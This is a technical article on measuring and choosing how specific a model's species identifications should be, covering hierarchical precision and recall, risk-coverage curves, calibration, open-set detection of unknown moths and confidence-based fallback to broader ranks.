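$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|T|}$$

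Hierarchical precision is the share of the model's claims that are true. Hierarchical recall is the share of the label that the model supplied. Over five ranks, the snout's path is Insecta, Lepidoptera, Erebidae, *Hypena* and *Hypena proboscidalis*, and some possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Groups claimed | Groups right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erebidae (correct family) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |
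| *Catocala nupta* (wrong species, same family) | 5 | 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| *Hypena* (correct genus) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| *Hypena rostralis* (wrong species, same genus) | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| *Amanita phalloides* (the death cap) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that names the correct family has the same recall as one that names the wrong species in that family. The second answer has lower precision because it adds a false genus and a false species. A developer who looked only at recall would see no penalty for guessing.

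Precision alone has the opposite flaw, because a model that calls every insect "an insect" scores a perfect 1. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues make this point about birds in their instructions for a program that improves prompts. Always answering "Bird" gives a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5 in their classification.

### When the expert's label stops at family

Now suppose the photograph is poor and the expert labels the moth only as Erebidae, so the label's path has three groups instead of five. A model that answers "Erebidae" gets 1 for both precision and recall. A model that answers *Hypena proboscidalis* also has a recall of 1, because its answer includes everything on the label, but its precision is 3/5, because the label doesn't include the genus or the species. Overcommitment lowers precision, while an answer that is true but too vague lowers recall.

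The score doesn't depend on why the expert stopped short of species. If the photograph shows too little, a precision of 3/5 is fair even when the species guess happens to be right. If the expert simply doesn't know the group, the model may have recognised the moth correctly and still lose precision for giving a more specific answer. Species-level labels can cause the reverse problem, because a lucky guess from a blurred photograph gets full marks if someone identified the moth from the specimen itself.

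### Placing free text in the classification

An encoder model's answer already has a place in the classification, but a generative model may write "This caterpillar is a species of moth", and a program has to decide which group that means. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' program tries four rules in order:

1. If the answer contains the name of a group, choose the most specific group it contains.
2. Otherwise, look for a group whose name shares a run of four, three or two words with the answer.
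3. Otherwise, find the ten names most similar to the answer. If they are almost equally similar, choose the most specific group that more than four of them belong to.
4. Otherwise, choose the single most similar name.

Their published examples include several mistakes:

| Photograph | Model's answer | Where the program placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Texan crescent, a butterfly | butterfly | Brush-footed butterflies, a family |
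| Gray petaltail, a dragonfly | Dragonfly | Skimmers, a different dragonfly family |
| Blue crane | Crane | Pelicans, herons, ibises and allies |
| Strawberry poison-dart frog | Strawberry poison frog | Animals |

The classification has no group called "butterfly", only "butterflies and moths", so the program chose a family with a similar name. The Texan crescent belongs to that family, so the model got credit for a family it never named. With the petaltail, the model lost credit through the same kind of mistake, although "dragonfly" was correct. The frog's name was nearly perfect, but the missing "dart" and the hyphen probably prevented a match by the first two rules. The ten most similar names may have had little in common except that they were all names of animals.

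Such errors distort measures of abstention because they often change the rank of an answer. The first rule also ignores the rest of the sentence, so "a crow, but not a fish crow" would count as "fish crow". The last rule always returns some group, even for "I can't tell". A test of abstention needs to detect such replies before matching answers to groups.

SpeciaRL (*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, 2026) scores answers without a classification by having a language model judge how correct and specific each one is.

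### What the scores showed

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested eight generative models, all since replaced by newer ones. For photographs from iNaturalist21, one of their two image collections, they always asked "What species is this?" GPT-4V gave the exact name for 14.4% of these photographs and LLaVA for 0.4%. The two models' hierarchical recall was much closer, at 0.687 and 0.630, because LLaVA's answers were usually right about some of the broader groups even when they missed the species.

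Recall also understates the differences between the models. GPT-4V named the exact species 35 times as often as LLaVA, but their average recall differed by less than 0.06. Much of the recall comes from the upper ranks, which are easy to get right. The answer "Bird" alone scores 0.5. The program also often adds a family to an answer, which can raise recall further.

The published precision figures can't be used to tell whether the models were overcommitting, because they conflict with the definition of precision. In the other collection, OVEN, which includes aircraft and other objects, GPT-4V gave the exact label for 78.9% of images. Each exact answer has a precision of 1, so the average should be at least 0.789, but the published figure is 0.168. In iNaturalist21, every label is a species, so an answer's path can't be longer than the label's, and precision can't be lower than recall. Yet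 all eight models have a precision of about 0.3 to 0.36 and a recall above 0.6. The precision figures must contain an error or come from a different formula. The definitions are still sound, and the recall figures are at least consistent with them.

### Wu-Palmer similarity

A single score is convenient for ranking models, and *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* uses Wu-Palmer similarity. If $d$ is a group's depth, counted in steps from the top of the classification, and $\ell$ is the most specific group that contains both the answer $\hat{y}$ and the label $y$, then

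$$\text{Wu-Palmer} = \frac{2\,d(\ell)}{d(\hat{y}) + d(y)}$$

The benchmark's example scores answers for a photograph of a green treefrog over six ranks, from phylum to species. The answer "barking treefrog", a species in the same genus, scores 0.83. A toad from another family scores 0.50, and a mouse scores 0.17.

For a single answer, Wu-Palmer similarity equals the F1 score of hierarchical precision and recall, so it doesn't show which of the two was low. In the five-rank example, the overly vague answer "Erebidae" scores $2 \times 3/(3+5) = 0.75$ when the label is *Hypena proboscidalis*. The overcommitted answer *Hypena proboscidalis* gets the same score when the label is Erebidae, because swapping the answer and the label doesn't change the formula.

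Averages hide the difference too. Suppose experts could label half of a set of moths to species and the other half only to family. One model names the correct species for the first half and also names species for the second half, always within the right family. Another model gives the correct family every time. Their scores are:

| Model | Average precision | Average recall | Average Wu-Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|
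| Always names a species | 0.8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Always stops at family | 1 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

Wu-Palmer similarity also implicitly sets how likely a guess must be to be right before it is worth making. If a model is certain that the moth is a *Hypena* and the label gives the species, stopping at the genus scores 8/9, or about 0.89. Naming a species scores 1 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 4/9. A museum that wants few wrong names would set a much higher threshold.

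The same benchmark also measures mistake severity, the number of ranks one must climb from the label to reach a group that also contains the answer. Severity can't detect overcommitment. If the label is Erebidae and the model names a species of Erebidae, the severity is 0 because the label already contains the answer. The benchmark's results suggest that this happens often at the phylum level. Llama-3.2-Vision answered 45% of the phylum questions wrong, but the average severity of those answers was only 0.16. An answer from another phylum would score 1, so most of the errors must have been smaller groups within the right phylum or old names for it.

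### Risk, coverage and confidence

Precision and recall describe the answers a model actually gave. They don't show what would happen if a user accepted only the confident ones. For that, researchers use coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors in $N$ cases, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the definitions as

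$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

Risk is undefined for a model that never answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage.

Take an invented set of 100 specimens for which two models each name 60 species correctly. Sort each model's answers from most to least confident, in five groups of 20:

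| Answers kept (coverage) | A: confidence in the added group | A: right in the added group | A: risk so far | B: confidence in the added group | B: right in the added group | B: risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 20 of 20 | 0% | 62% | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| 40% | 95% | 18 of 20 | 5% | 61% | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 12 of 20 | 17% | 60% | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 7 of 20 | 29% | 59% | 12 of 20 | 40% |
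| 100% | 70% | 3 of 20 | 40% | 58% | 12 of 20 | 40% |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but model A's confidence ranks its right answers above most of its wrong ones, while model B's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. A user who can tolerate one wrong name in twenty could therefore accept 40 names from model A, but no confidence threshold would make model B accurate enough.

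Where to stop on the curve depends on how serious an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the score coverage × (1 − risk − $\tau$), where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable chance of being right. If $\tau$ is 0.75, model A scores 0.08 at 40% coverage, 0.05 at 60% and −0.15 when it answers everything. Model B's score is negative at every level of coverage, so it should always abstain.

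Calibration is a separate property, and here the two models change places. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Model B's gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 percentage points, so its error is only 1.2 points. Model A is badly overconfident in its last three groups, and its error is 27.2 points. A developer who chose the model with the lower calibration error would choose the one that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) makes the same point about a detector that always gives the average rate as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to answer.

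Model A's fault is also easier to correct. Using a separate set of labelled specimens, a developer could change its 95% to 90% and its 80% to 35% without changing the order of the answers. No such adjustment would help model B. Until a developer corrects them, model A's percentages will overstate its accuracy. If users accept every answer with a confidence of 80% or more, 29% of the names will be wrong.

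Calibration error also has weaknesses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that it depends on the number of groups, and that a uniformly confident model can get a low error on an easy test. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that tiny changes in confidence can change it greatly. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an error of 0. If its confidence moves to 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, and each value forms its own group, the error jumps to about 50 points, even though the model now separates right answers from wrong ones better.

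Risk estimates at the left end of the risk-coverage curve are less reliable because few answers remain there. Model A made no errors in its 20 most confident answers, but a model with a true error rate of 14% would do that about one time in twenty. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk when fewer than 50 answers remain.

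Many papers summarise the curve by the area under it. A single confident error adds a lot to that area because it raises the risk at every level of coverage from that point on, most of all where the model answers for few specimens. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the errors by all specimens instead of only the answered ones. The area under the resulting curve is the share of all specimens that get a wrong name, averaged over every level of coverage. It is 0.11 for model A and 0.20 for model B.

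These definitions treat an answer as either given or withheld. For identifications, one can apply them separately at each rank, so that "Erebidae" counts as an answer at family and an abstention at genus. Hierarchical selective classification makes moving to a higher rank part of the method.

### What a sound test of abstention needs

A test should include both familiar and unfamiliar specimens, because a model that always stops at family seems suitably cautious on unfamiliar specimens but too cautious on familiar ones. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* uses the number of images in a large public collection as a proxy for familiarity, and divides groups of organisms into thirds by that number. Average accuracy was 49.7% for the most photographed third, 34.2% for the middle third and 19.0% for the least photographed, and accuracy fell in that order for every model. The familiar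 and unfamiliar sets should also have similar organisms and picture quality, because differences in either could affect the result.

Experts must be able to stop a label at a rank above species and record why. Ideally each specimen would have two labels, one identifying the organism from the specimen or its DNA, and one giving the finest rank that the photograph supports. The first would show which of a model's answers are wrong, and the second would show which are lucky guesses or needlessly cautious. Several experts would have to set the second label, since they may disagree about what a photograph shows.

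The prompt must allow "unknown" at every rank and stay the same across specimens and models. Even a seemingly harmless change can alter many answers while barely affecting accuracy. In *Beyond Naming Accuracy*, Li and Zhang (2026) gave BioCLIP-2 the same camera-trap pictures with a list of common names and then with a list of scientific names. Its accuracy was 34.97% with common names and 34.94% with scientific names, but it chose a different species for 52.89% of the pictures. For most of those pictures, both choices were wrong.

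A single fixed prompt can still favour one model. Li and Zhang also measured how often BioCLIP-2 and a newer version, BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, changed their answers when only the sentence around the name changed. With one set of four sentences, the newer model's rate was 16 percentage points lower than BioCLIP-2's, and with another it was 8 points higher. It is therefore better to repeat the whole test with several prompts, each fixed in advance, and report the spread.

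The results should report separately how often the model went beyond the rank the evidence supports and how often it stopped short of it. Average precision and recall come close to this, but an answer on the wrong branch lowers both. Separate counts of answers that were too specific, too vague or on the wrong branch would be easier to interpret. For models that report confidence, separate risk-coverage curves for familiar and unfamiliar specimens would show whether one threshold works for both.

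Finally, evaluators have to check that the names are right, counting older names for the same organism as correct. Chiranjeevi and colleagues used a discovery score that omits this check. Evaluators would expose this kind of flaw before publishing a ranking if they also scored two trivial programs, one that always names a species and one that always writes "Unknown".

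## Choosing the rank from the model's confidence

An encoder model gives a probability to every species on its list, and a user can choose a rank from those probabilities without retraining the model. For a photograph of a moth, three species in one genus might get .38, .34 and .13, while species in other genera share the remaining .15. A moth of any of those three species belongs to the genus, so the genus gets .38 + .34 + .13 = .85. With a threshold of .8, the genus qualifies but no species does, so the answer is the genus.

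A group's total probability is never lower than that of anything inside it, so confidence never falls as the rank gets broader. It reaches 1 at the top of the classification, so some answer always meets the threshold, even if it is only "moth".

### When the totals mislead

Adding up species probabilities within a genus makes an answer more cautious only if the model has spread its probability over several species. If the model gives an unfamiliar moth a probability of .92 for one wrong species, the total for that species' genus is at least .92, and a threshold of .8 produces the wrong species name. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, a method for rejecting unfamiliar insects, explain that the hardest unknown species can resemble just a few known ones, and the model may confidently assign them to one of those.

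A large genus can also reach a high total probability through many weak matches. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with each of the two species in a small genus and 0.25 with each of the 100 species in a large one. With the softmax constant $\tau$ at 0.01, each species in the small genus gets 14% and each in the large genus gets 0.7%. The large genus still totals 71%, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 although none of its species is the best match.

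The large genus's 71% would be justified if the probabilities were accurate, but the small probabilities on a long list may only reflect that all moths look somewhat alike. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, can make the problem worse. It adjusts $\tau$ to fit the probabilities to a set of labelled photographs, which for an overconfident model means raising $\tau$. The large genus would get 92% at $\tau = 0.02$, but only 11% at $\tau = 0.005$.

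### Maximising information at a required accuracy

In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues treated the choice of rank as a trade-off between accuracy and information. If the list has $N$ species and a group $v$ contains $n_v$ of them, naming the group correctly gives

$$r_v = \log_2 N - \log_2 n_v$$

bits of information. A species gives the most, and the top of the classification gives none. The aim is to give as much correct information as possible while keeping the share of correct answers at or above a required level.

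Their algorithm chooses the group with the highest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$, where $r_v$ is the reward for correctly naming the group, $p_v$ is the group's total probability and $\lambda$ is a bonus for being right at any rank. Suppose the list has 1,024 moths, the genus from the opening example has 8 species, and its family has 64 species and a total probability of .95. The reward $r_v$ is then 10 bits for a species, 7 bits for the genus and 4 bits for the family.

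| Bonus λ | Best species (.38) | Genus (.85) | Family (.95) | "Moth" (1) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.95 | 3.8 | 0 | Genus |
| 30 | 15.2 | 31.45 | 32.3 | 30 | Family |
| 100 | 41.8 | 90.95 | 98.8 | 100 | "Moth" |

A larger bonus makes the answers more cautious. The algorithm tries different values on labelled images until the accuracy is just high enough, then uses the same bonus for every new image.

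Deng and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs with the classifiers of the time. With 1,000 categories, their classifier was right 41.5% of the time when it always gave the most specific label. When they required 90% accuracy, it gave the most specific label for 28% of the images, a broader one for 55%, and the uninformative "entity" for 17%. With over 7,000 categories, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%.

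The researchers also removed five categories from training, including German shepherds and ambulances. A conventional classifier must get these wrong because their names aren't on its list. The new algorithm often gave a correct broader label, such as "dog". However, the accuracy requirement covered only the training categories, so a user can't assume 90% accuracy for unfamiliar ones.

### Climbing from the best match

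Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, proposed a simpler rule:

1. Correct the probabilities with temperature scaling.
2. Add them up for every group.
3. Start at the most probable species.
4. Move up one rank at a time until the total reaches the threshold.

This rule can avoid the problem with large genera. In the example with 100 weak matches, it starts at one of the two best-matching species (14%) and moves up to the small genus (29%). That is still below the 70% threshold, so it moves up again to the family. A rule that picks the most specific group above the threshold would have named the large genus. Moving up doesn't help if the best-matching species is itself in the large genus, or if a wrong species starts at 92%.

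With climbing, raising the threshold can make a correct answer broader but never wrong, because the answer only moves up through groups that contain the original one. The rule that picks the most specific group can jump to a different branch when the threshold changes.

To compare the rules, Goren and colleagues extended coverage to partial answers. An answer that names a group of $n_v$ species from a list of $N$ has a coverage of

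$$1 - \frac{\log n_v}{\log N}$$

On a list of 10,000 species, an answer that names a species has a coverage of 1, one that names a genus of 10 species has a coverage of .75, and one that names a family of 1,000 species has a coverage of .25. In one example, an image classifier got 13% of its answers wrong when it always gave the most specific label. A threshold of .77 reduced this to 4%, with an average coverage of .8.

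In tests on six classifiers trained on iNaturalist photographs, climbing reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 24% compared with either naming a species or abstaining. Picking the most specific group above the threshold reduced it by 10%. For 1,115 classifiers of everyday images, the reductions were 15% and 7%.

They also compared CLIP models that match images to names with versions that have the same image encoder but a classifier trained on labelled photographs. On average, the trained classifiers did 45% better on the same measure. Someone with labelled photographs of the local species may therefore get better results by training a small classifier on the encoder's vectors, without changing the encoder.

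### Setting the threshold from labelled specimens

A threshold of .8 doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy unless the model is well calibrated. Goren and colleagues instead set the threshold using specimens whose identity is known. For each specimen, they find the lowest threshold at which the climbing rule would have given a correct answer. If the species (.38) is wrong but the genus (.85) is right, that threshold is just above .38. If the genus is also wrong but the family is right, it is just above .85. If the species is right, any threshold works, so the lowest is 0.

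They then sort these values in ascending order and, for $n$ specimens and a target accuracy of $1-\alpha$, choose the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Suppose there are 19 specimens and the model names 12 correctly to species. The other seven need thresholds just above .38, .45, .52, .60, .71, .85 and .92. For a target of 90%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is just above .85. At that threshold, 18 of the 19 answers are right.

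The researchers compared this method with Deng and colleagues' algorithm on the 1,115 everyday-image classifiers, using 5,000 labelled images each time. At a target of 95%, the average accuracy error was 0.02 percentage points for the new method and 0.69 for Deng and colleagues'. With 5,000 images, chance would typically move a single run by about 0.3 points, so the 0.02 must be an average in which overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The new method also kept more detail at a target of 99%, with a coverage of .40 against .22, but at 90% the two methods had almost equal coverage.

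A 95% accuracy target applies to all answers together, including the broadest ones. If 40% of the answers are just "moth" and all of those are correct, the 5% that are wrong must be among the other 60%, so about one in twelve of those more specific answers is wrong.

The guarantee also requires the labelled specimens and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Clear iNaturalist photographs of common moths are not exchangeable with a catch from a rainforest light trap. Suppose a threshold gives 95% accuracy on familiar species, but 30% of the catch is unfamiliar and the model is right about only half of those. The overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%, and the method would not reveal the shortfall.

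A confidence threshold can work very well when new images resemble the training images. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) found that a system that answered only when confident could handle 99.3% of the data from a Serengeti project with 96.6% accuracy, the same as human volunteers. But the test images came from the same project as the training images, the list had only 48 species, and about three quarters of the project's photographs showed no animal.

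Thresholds chosen on one set of images may not improve results on another. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) chose thresholds for a British camera-trap classifier using 4,626 labelled images, all of which contained animals. On 20,212 images from another project, of which 2,857 were empty, those thresholds hardly changed the accuracy and lowered the average F1 score per species from 0.850, with the default settings, to 0.837.

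### Detecting species that are not on the list

None of these methods helps when the model gives an unfamiliar moth a probability of .92 for the wrong species. Open-set detection adds a separate test of whether the specimen belongs to any species on the list. The simplest test flags the specimen as unknown if the highest species probability falls below a threshold. This test also misses the moth with .92, but it can catch unfamiliar specimens when the model spreads the probability across several species.

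An energy score uses the similarities before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$$

A low energy means that the image strongly matches at least one name on the list. In the earlier example, the top name got 88% for both the pine and the teapot, but the pine's energy was −30.1 and the teapot's was −10.1. An energy threshold could therefore reject the teapot and still accept the pine, which a probability threshold could not do.

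Energy usually doesn't work better on insects, though. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers on moths from three regions and tested 38 ways to detect species absent from training. The unknown species included moths from in and around each region, moths from Australia, and other animals, mostly insects. The scores are calculated like RealBirdID's separation score, but for unknown versus known species, so guessing would score 50.

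| Region | Nearby moths: maximum probability | Nearby moths: energy | Australian moths: maximum probability | Australian moths: energy | Non-moths: maximum probability | Non-moths: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 86.7 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Western Europe | 86.0 | 69.7 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 94.5 | 88.8 |
| Central America | 86.7 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

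A likely explanation is that an unknown moth still looks like a moth. It matches several known species fairly well, which makes its energy low, but the probability is split among those species, so none gets a high probability. For a beetle, which matches all of the known moths poorly, energy does about as well as maximum probability.

These scores are much better than the near-chance results in RealBirdID, but the tasks differ. The moths were unfamiliar species, whereas the bird photographs did not show a feature needed to identify the species. A model's confidence may therefore be a useful sign of an unfamiliar species even if it is a poor sign of missing evidence.

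Chen and colleagues also checked that the classifiers weren't relying on the background. On a subset of the Central American photographs, maximum probability scored 80.0. Covering the background lowered the score only to 76.0, while covering the moth lowered it to 46.6.

### The same tests on BioCLIP

Chen and colleagues also tested BioCLIP, without further training, on known moths that were in its training data and unknown moths that were not.

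| Score used to detect unknown nearby moths | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, maximum probability | 65.2 | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| BioCLIP, highest similarity | 77.9 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| BioCLIP, energy | 55.9 | 56.1 | 53.1 |
| Regional classifier, maximum probability | 87.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 |

The best confidence measure for BioCLIP was the highest similarity before the softmax, which the "none of these" rule mentioned earlier also uses. Using the measure that worked best for the regional classifiers would have lost 5 to 13 points.

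BioCLIP's energy score performed close to chance, possibly because of how the researchers scaled the similarities. With a small $\tau$, the best match dominates the sum, so energy should give nearly the same result as the highest similarity. Without that scaling, each of the hundreds of weak matches counts almost as much as the best one. The large gap between the two scores suggests that the researchers left out the scaling.

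BioCLIP also identified only 24% of the known North American moths correctly, compared with 90% for the regional classifier. Moths and butterflies made up less than 2% of the species in its training data. Many of the "known" species may therefore have been nearly as poorly represented there as the unknown ones.

More accurate classifiers generally make better detectors. The *CUBE* tests used larger images and a newer classifier, which was 93.7% accurate on known moths, compared with about 85% for the older one. The best detector that left the classifier unchanged scored 92.7 on nearby Central American moths.

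### How many alarms are false

A museum can't tell from a score of 90 or more how many of the flagged moths will really be unknown, because that depends heavily on how common unknown moths are in the catch.

An earlier version of the moth study, *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), tested detectors on moths from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The moths included 133 species absent from the training data, and DNA suggested that 59 of these were new to science. The researchers chose a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown nearby moths in the main Central American test. At that threshold, a variant of maximum probability caught 97% of the unknown moths from the island, and 84% of the moths it flagged were unknown.

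The 84% is less impressive than it sounds because the test had few known moths. The percentages correspond to the detector flagging 192 of 197 images of unknown species and 37 images of known ones. If the 27 known species averaged 1.5 images each, as the unknown species did, there were about 40 images of known species in total. In that case, the detector flagged nearly every image, and a program that flagged them all would have been right 83% of the time.

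Tan and colleagues report the false alarms directly in *CUBE*. The best detector that left the classifier unchanged flagged 22% of known moths as unknown when its threshold caught 95% of the unknown moths from the same island. In a catch of 10,000 moths with 100 unknown ones, it would flag 95 unknown moths and 2,178 known ones, so about 4% of the alarms would be right. If half of the catch were unknown, 81% of the alarms would be right.

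### Which rank to give an unknown species

A detector only gives a reason to withhold the species name, so the user still has to decide which rank to report. The composition of the moth dataset limits how often each rank can be right. Of the 617 unknown nearby species in northeastern North America, 75% belong to a genus with at least one known species, but in Central America only 45% do. Any genus the classifier can name for the other 55% of the Central American species is wrong.

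Reporting the family is much safer, because at least 97% of the unknown nearby species in each region belong to a family on the classifier's list. For Australian moths tested against the Central American list, the share falls to 73%, and only 3% belong to a listed genus. In poorly studied regions, it would therefore be sensible to report a flagged moth at family level if the model's total for the family is high enough. The classifier may still choose the wrong family, so these percentages are upper limits on its accuracy.

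### Fallback in SpeciesNet

SpeciesNet is a camera-trap classifier with over 2,000 labels, trained on more than 65 million images. It uses location to filter its answers and returns a genus, family or broader group when it is uncertain. Fergus tested it on 20,212 British images with the location set to the United Kingdom. It often gave broad labels:

| SpeciesNet's answer | Images |
|---|---|
| Rabbit and hare family | 2,609 |
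| Deer family | 2,264 |
| Animal | 734 |
| Bird | 653 |
| Mammal | 506 |

These five labels account for a third of its answers. SpeciesNet gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty image, 59.0% of the time. This rose to 73.4% when Fergus accepted certain broader labels, such as the rabbit and hare family for a rabbit. With that scoring, its average precision across species was the highest of the four models tested, at 0.911, but its average recall was the lowest, at 0.605.

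The recall figure counts many true answers as misses. Fergus did not accept "deer family" for a roe deer, because the family includes several of the species that the test was meant to distinguish. SpeciesNet therefore missed about 2,600 of the 5,361 roe deer images. If nearly all of its 2,264 "deer family" answers were for roe deer, as the mix of animals suggests, then more than four fifths of those misses were true but too broad. These answers lowered recall without affecting the precision of any species, which partly explains the gap between the two scores.

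DeepFaune-UK v1.2, Fergus's own classifier, runs the opposite risk because it has to choose one of 28 labels for every animal. It labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer. But it gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty image, 88.8% of the time, so its users would get far more usable names.

Whether "deer family" is specific enough depends on the purpose. It is enough to show whether deer visit a site. But the legal shooting season for deer in England and Wales depends on the species, and Fergus points out that a survey that reports only "deer" cannot support a lawful cull plan. Squirrels raise a similar problem, since British law protects the red squirrel and lists the grey as invasive.

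### Location and the limits of iNaturalist's range maps

iNaturalist can suggest groups above species, and it also uses a location model, the geomodel, to estimate where each species is likely to occur. Location can make an answer more specific. Suppose the best of the three moths with .38, .34 and .13 is the only one found locally, and the filter also removes all but .05 of the probability in other genera. The total left is .43, so the local species now gets .38/.43 = .88 and passes a threshold of .8.

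That is an improvement if the range map is right. If the map wrongly leaves out the true species, the filter turns a correct genus into a confident but wrong species. If the map includes species that don't occur in the area, the model can still wrongly name them.

In the iNaturalist forum thread *Force computer vision to back off on the specificity of suggested IDs*, a user complained about the second problem, giving the example of *Vulgichneumon brevicinctor*, another ichneumonid wasp. Its Research Grade observations were all in North America, but the geomodel's range for it extended far beyond them and covered large areas of ocean. The user suspected that two or three stray records in the training data might have caused this.

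The user wanted iNaturalist to limit each range to a zone around the Research Grade records, or to be more cautious outside the known range. Another proposal was to drop geographical outliers before training the geomodel. A strict limit would reduce guesses like this one, but it could also hide a species that has just arrived in a new country. Falling back to genus or family outside the known range would avoid naming a species with confidence or wrongly ruling one out.

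Tests can exaggerate the benefit of location. Adding coordinates to *CUBE* raised its score for detecting Australian moths from 98.7 to 99.7, but coordinates alone can show that a photograph is from Australia rather than Central America. On the moths from Barro Colorado Island, adding location slightly lowered the score, from 96.1 to 95.7, and raised the false alarm rate from 16.1% to 19.5%.

### Confidence in a written answer

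A generative model has no fixed list of species whose probabilities can be added up, but its token probabilities can serve a similar purpose. Suppose it writes "Pinus" with a probability of .85 and then "strobus" with a probability of .45. The full name then has a probability of .85 × .45, or about .38. With a threshold of .8, a program could keep the genus and replace the second word with "species uncertain".

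However, token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a name, which depends on its usual wording as well as the photograph. A model that is certain of the species may divide its probability between "eastern white pine", "white pine" and "*Pinus strobus*". If the model has already reasoned its way to a name, it will probably give that name a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Lawrence and colleagues' method for RealBirdID has a similar limitation.

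A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, which requires no access to token probabilities, but the ratings may be too coarse to be useful. In Paez Salamanca's test on vertebrate photographs, GPT-5.2 rated most of its answers as medium confidence, and few of those were right. Accepting only its high-confidence answers would have left names for 1.5% of the photographs, and there was no threshold between that and accepting the medium-confidence answers too.

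Agreement across repeated answers gives a finer scale of confidence. Suppose a model identifies the same photograph ten times and answers *Pinus strobus* four times, *Pinus resinosa* three times, *Pinus rigida* once and spruces twice. The top species has 40% agreement and the genus has 80%, so the user can move from species to genus as with an encoder's probabilities. A program has to match synonyms and common names before counting the answers, and ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

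Kalai and colleagues' safeguard checked whether two answers to the same text-only factual question agreed. It removed many of GPT-5's errors, but the model also answered far fewer questions, and a quarter of its remaining answers were wrong.

Li and Zhang's test with camera-trap pictures provides some evidence for images, although it used an encoder model, BioCLIP-2. The model chose the same species whether it was given common or scientific names for 47% of the pictures. The published figures imply that it was right on between 46% and 74% of these, compared with about 35% of all the pictures. Accepting only matching answers would have raised accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, but left more than half of the pictures without a species.

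These tests used different models and questions, so they can't show which signal is best for identifying organisms. Agreement has the clearest benefit in the published figures and can be measured at every rank. But like an encoder's probabilities, it can be high when the name is wrong. A model that gives an unfamiliar moth the same wrong name ten times out of ten will appear completely certain.

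## Training and steering a model to hold back

A threshold can only use the confidence a model already has, but developers can also change the model itself. Training adjusts its parameters, which changes how it answers from then on. Steering leaves the parameters alone and alters the numbers it computes while processing a question.

Of the five methods described here, only SpeciaRL used photographs of organisms. The others used general photographs, images with possible safety risks, or text, so they might work for species identification, but their results don't show that they do.

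### How SpeciaRL grades an answer

SpeciaRL's developers wanted to fix answers that are too broad. They had found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often answered "flower" or "dog" when it could have given a more exact name, and they wanted more exact names without more errors. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, a language model compares each answer with the label and puts it in one of six categories:

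| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Blue-winged warbler" for a golden-winged warbler | None |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | 1 |
| Generic | "Bird" for a golden-winged warbler | 2 |
| Less specific | "Warbler" for a golden-winged warbler | 3 |
| Specific | The labelled name or a synonym | 4 |
| More specific | "Samoyed" when the label is only "dog" | 4 |

If $n$ is the number of photographs, $n_W$ the number of wrong answers and $s_i$ the score of answer $i$, then

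$$\text{correctness} = 1 - \frac{n_W}{n}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{1}{n - n_W}\sum_{i \text{ not wrong}} \frac{s_i}{4}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity. An abstention counts as correct but adds little to specificity. A program that always gave a true but generic answer, such as "car" for every car, would score 1 for correctness, 0.5 for specificity and 0.67 overall.

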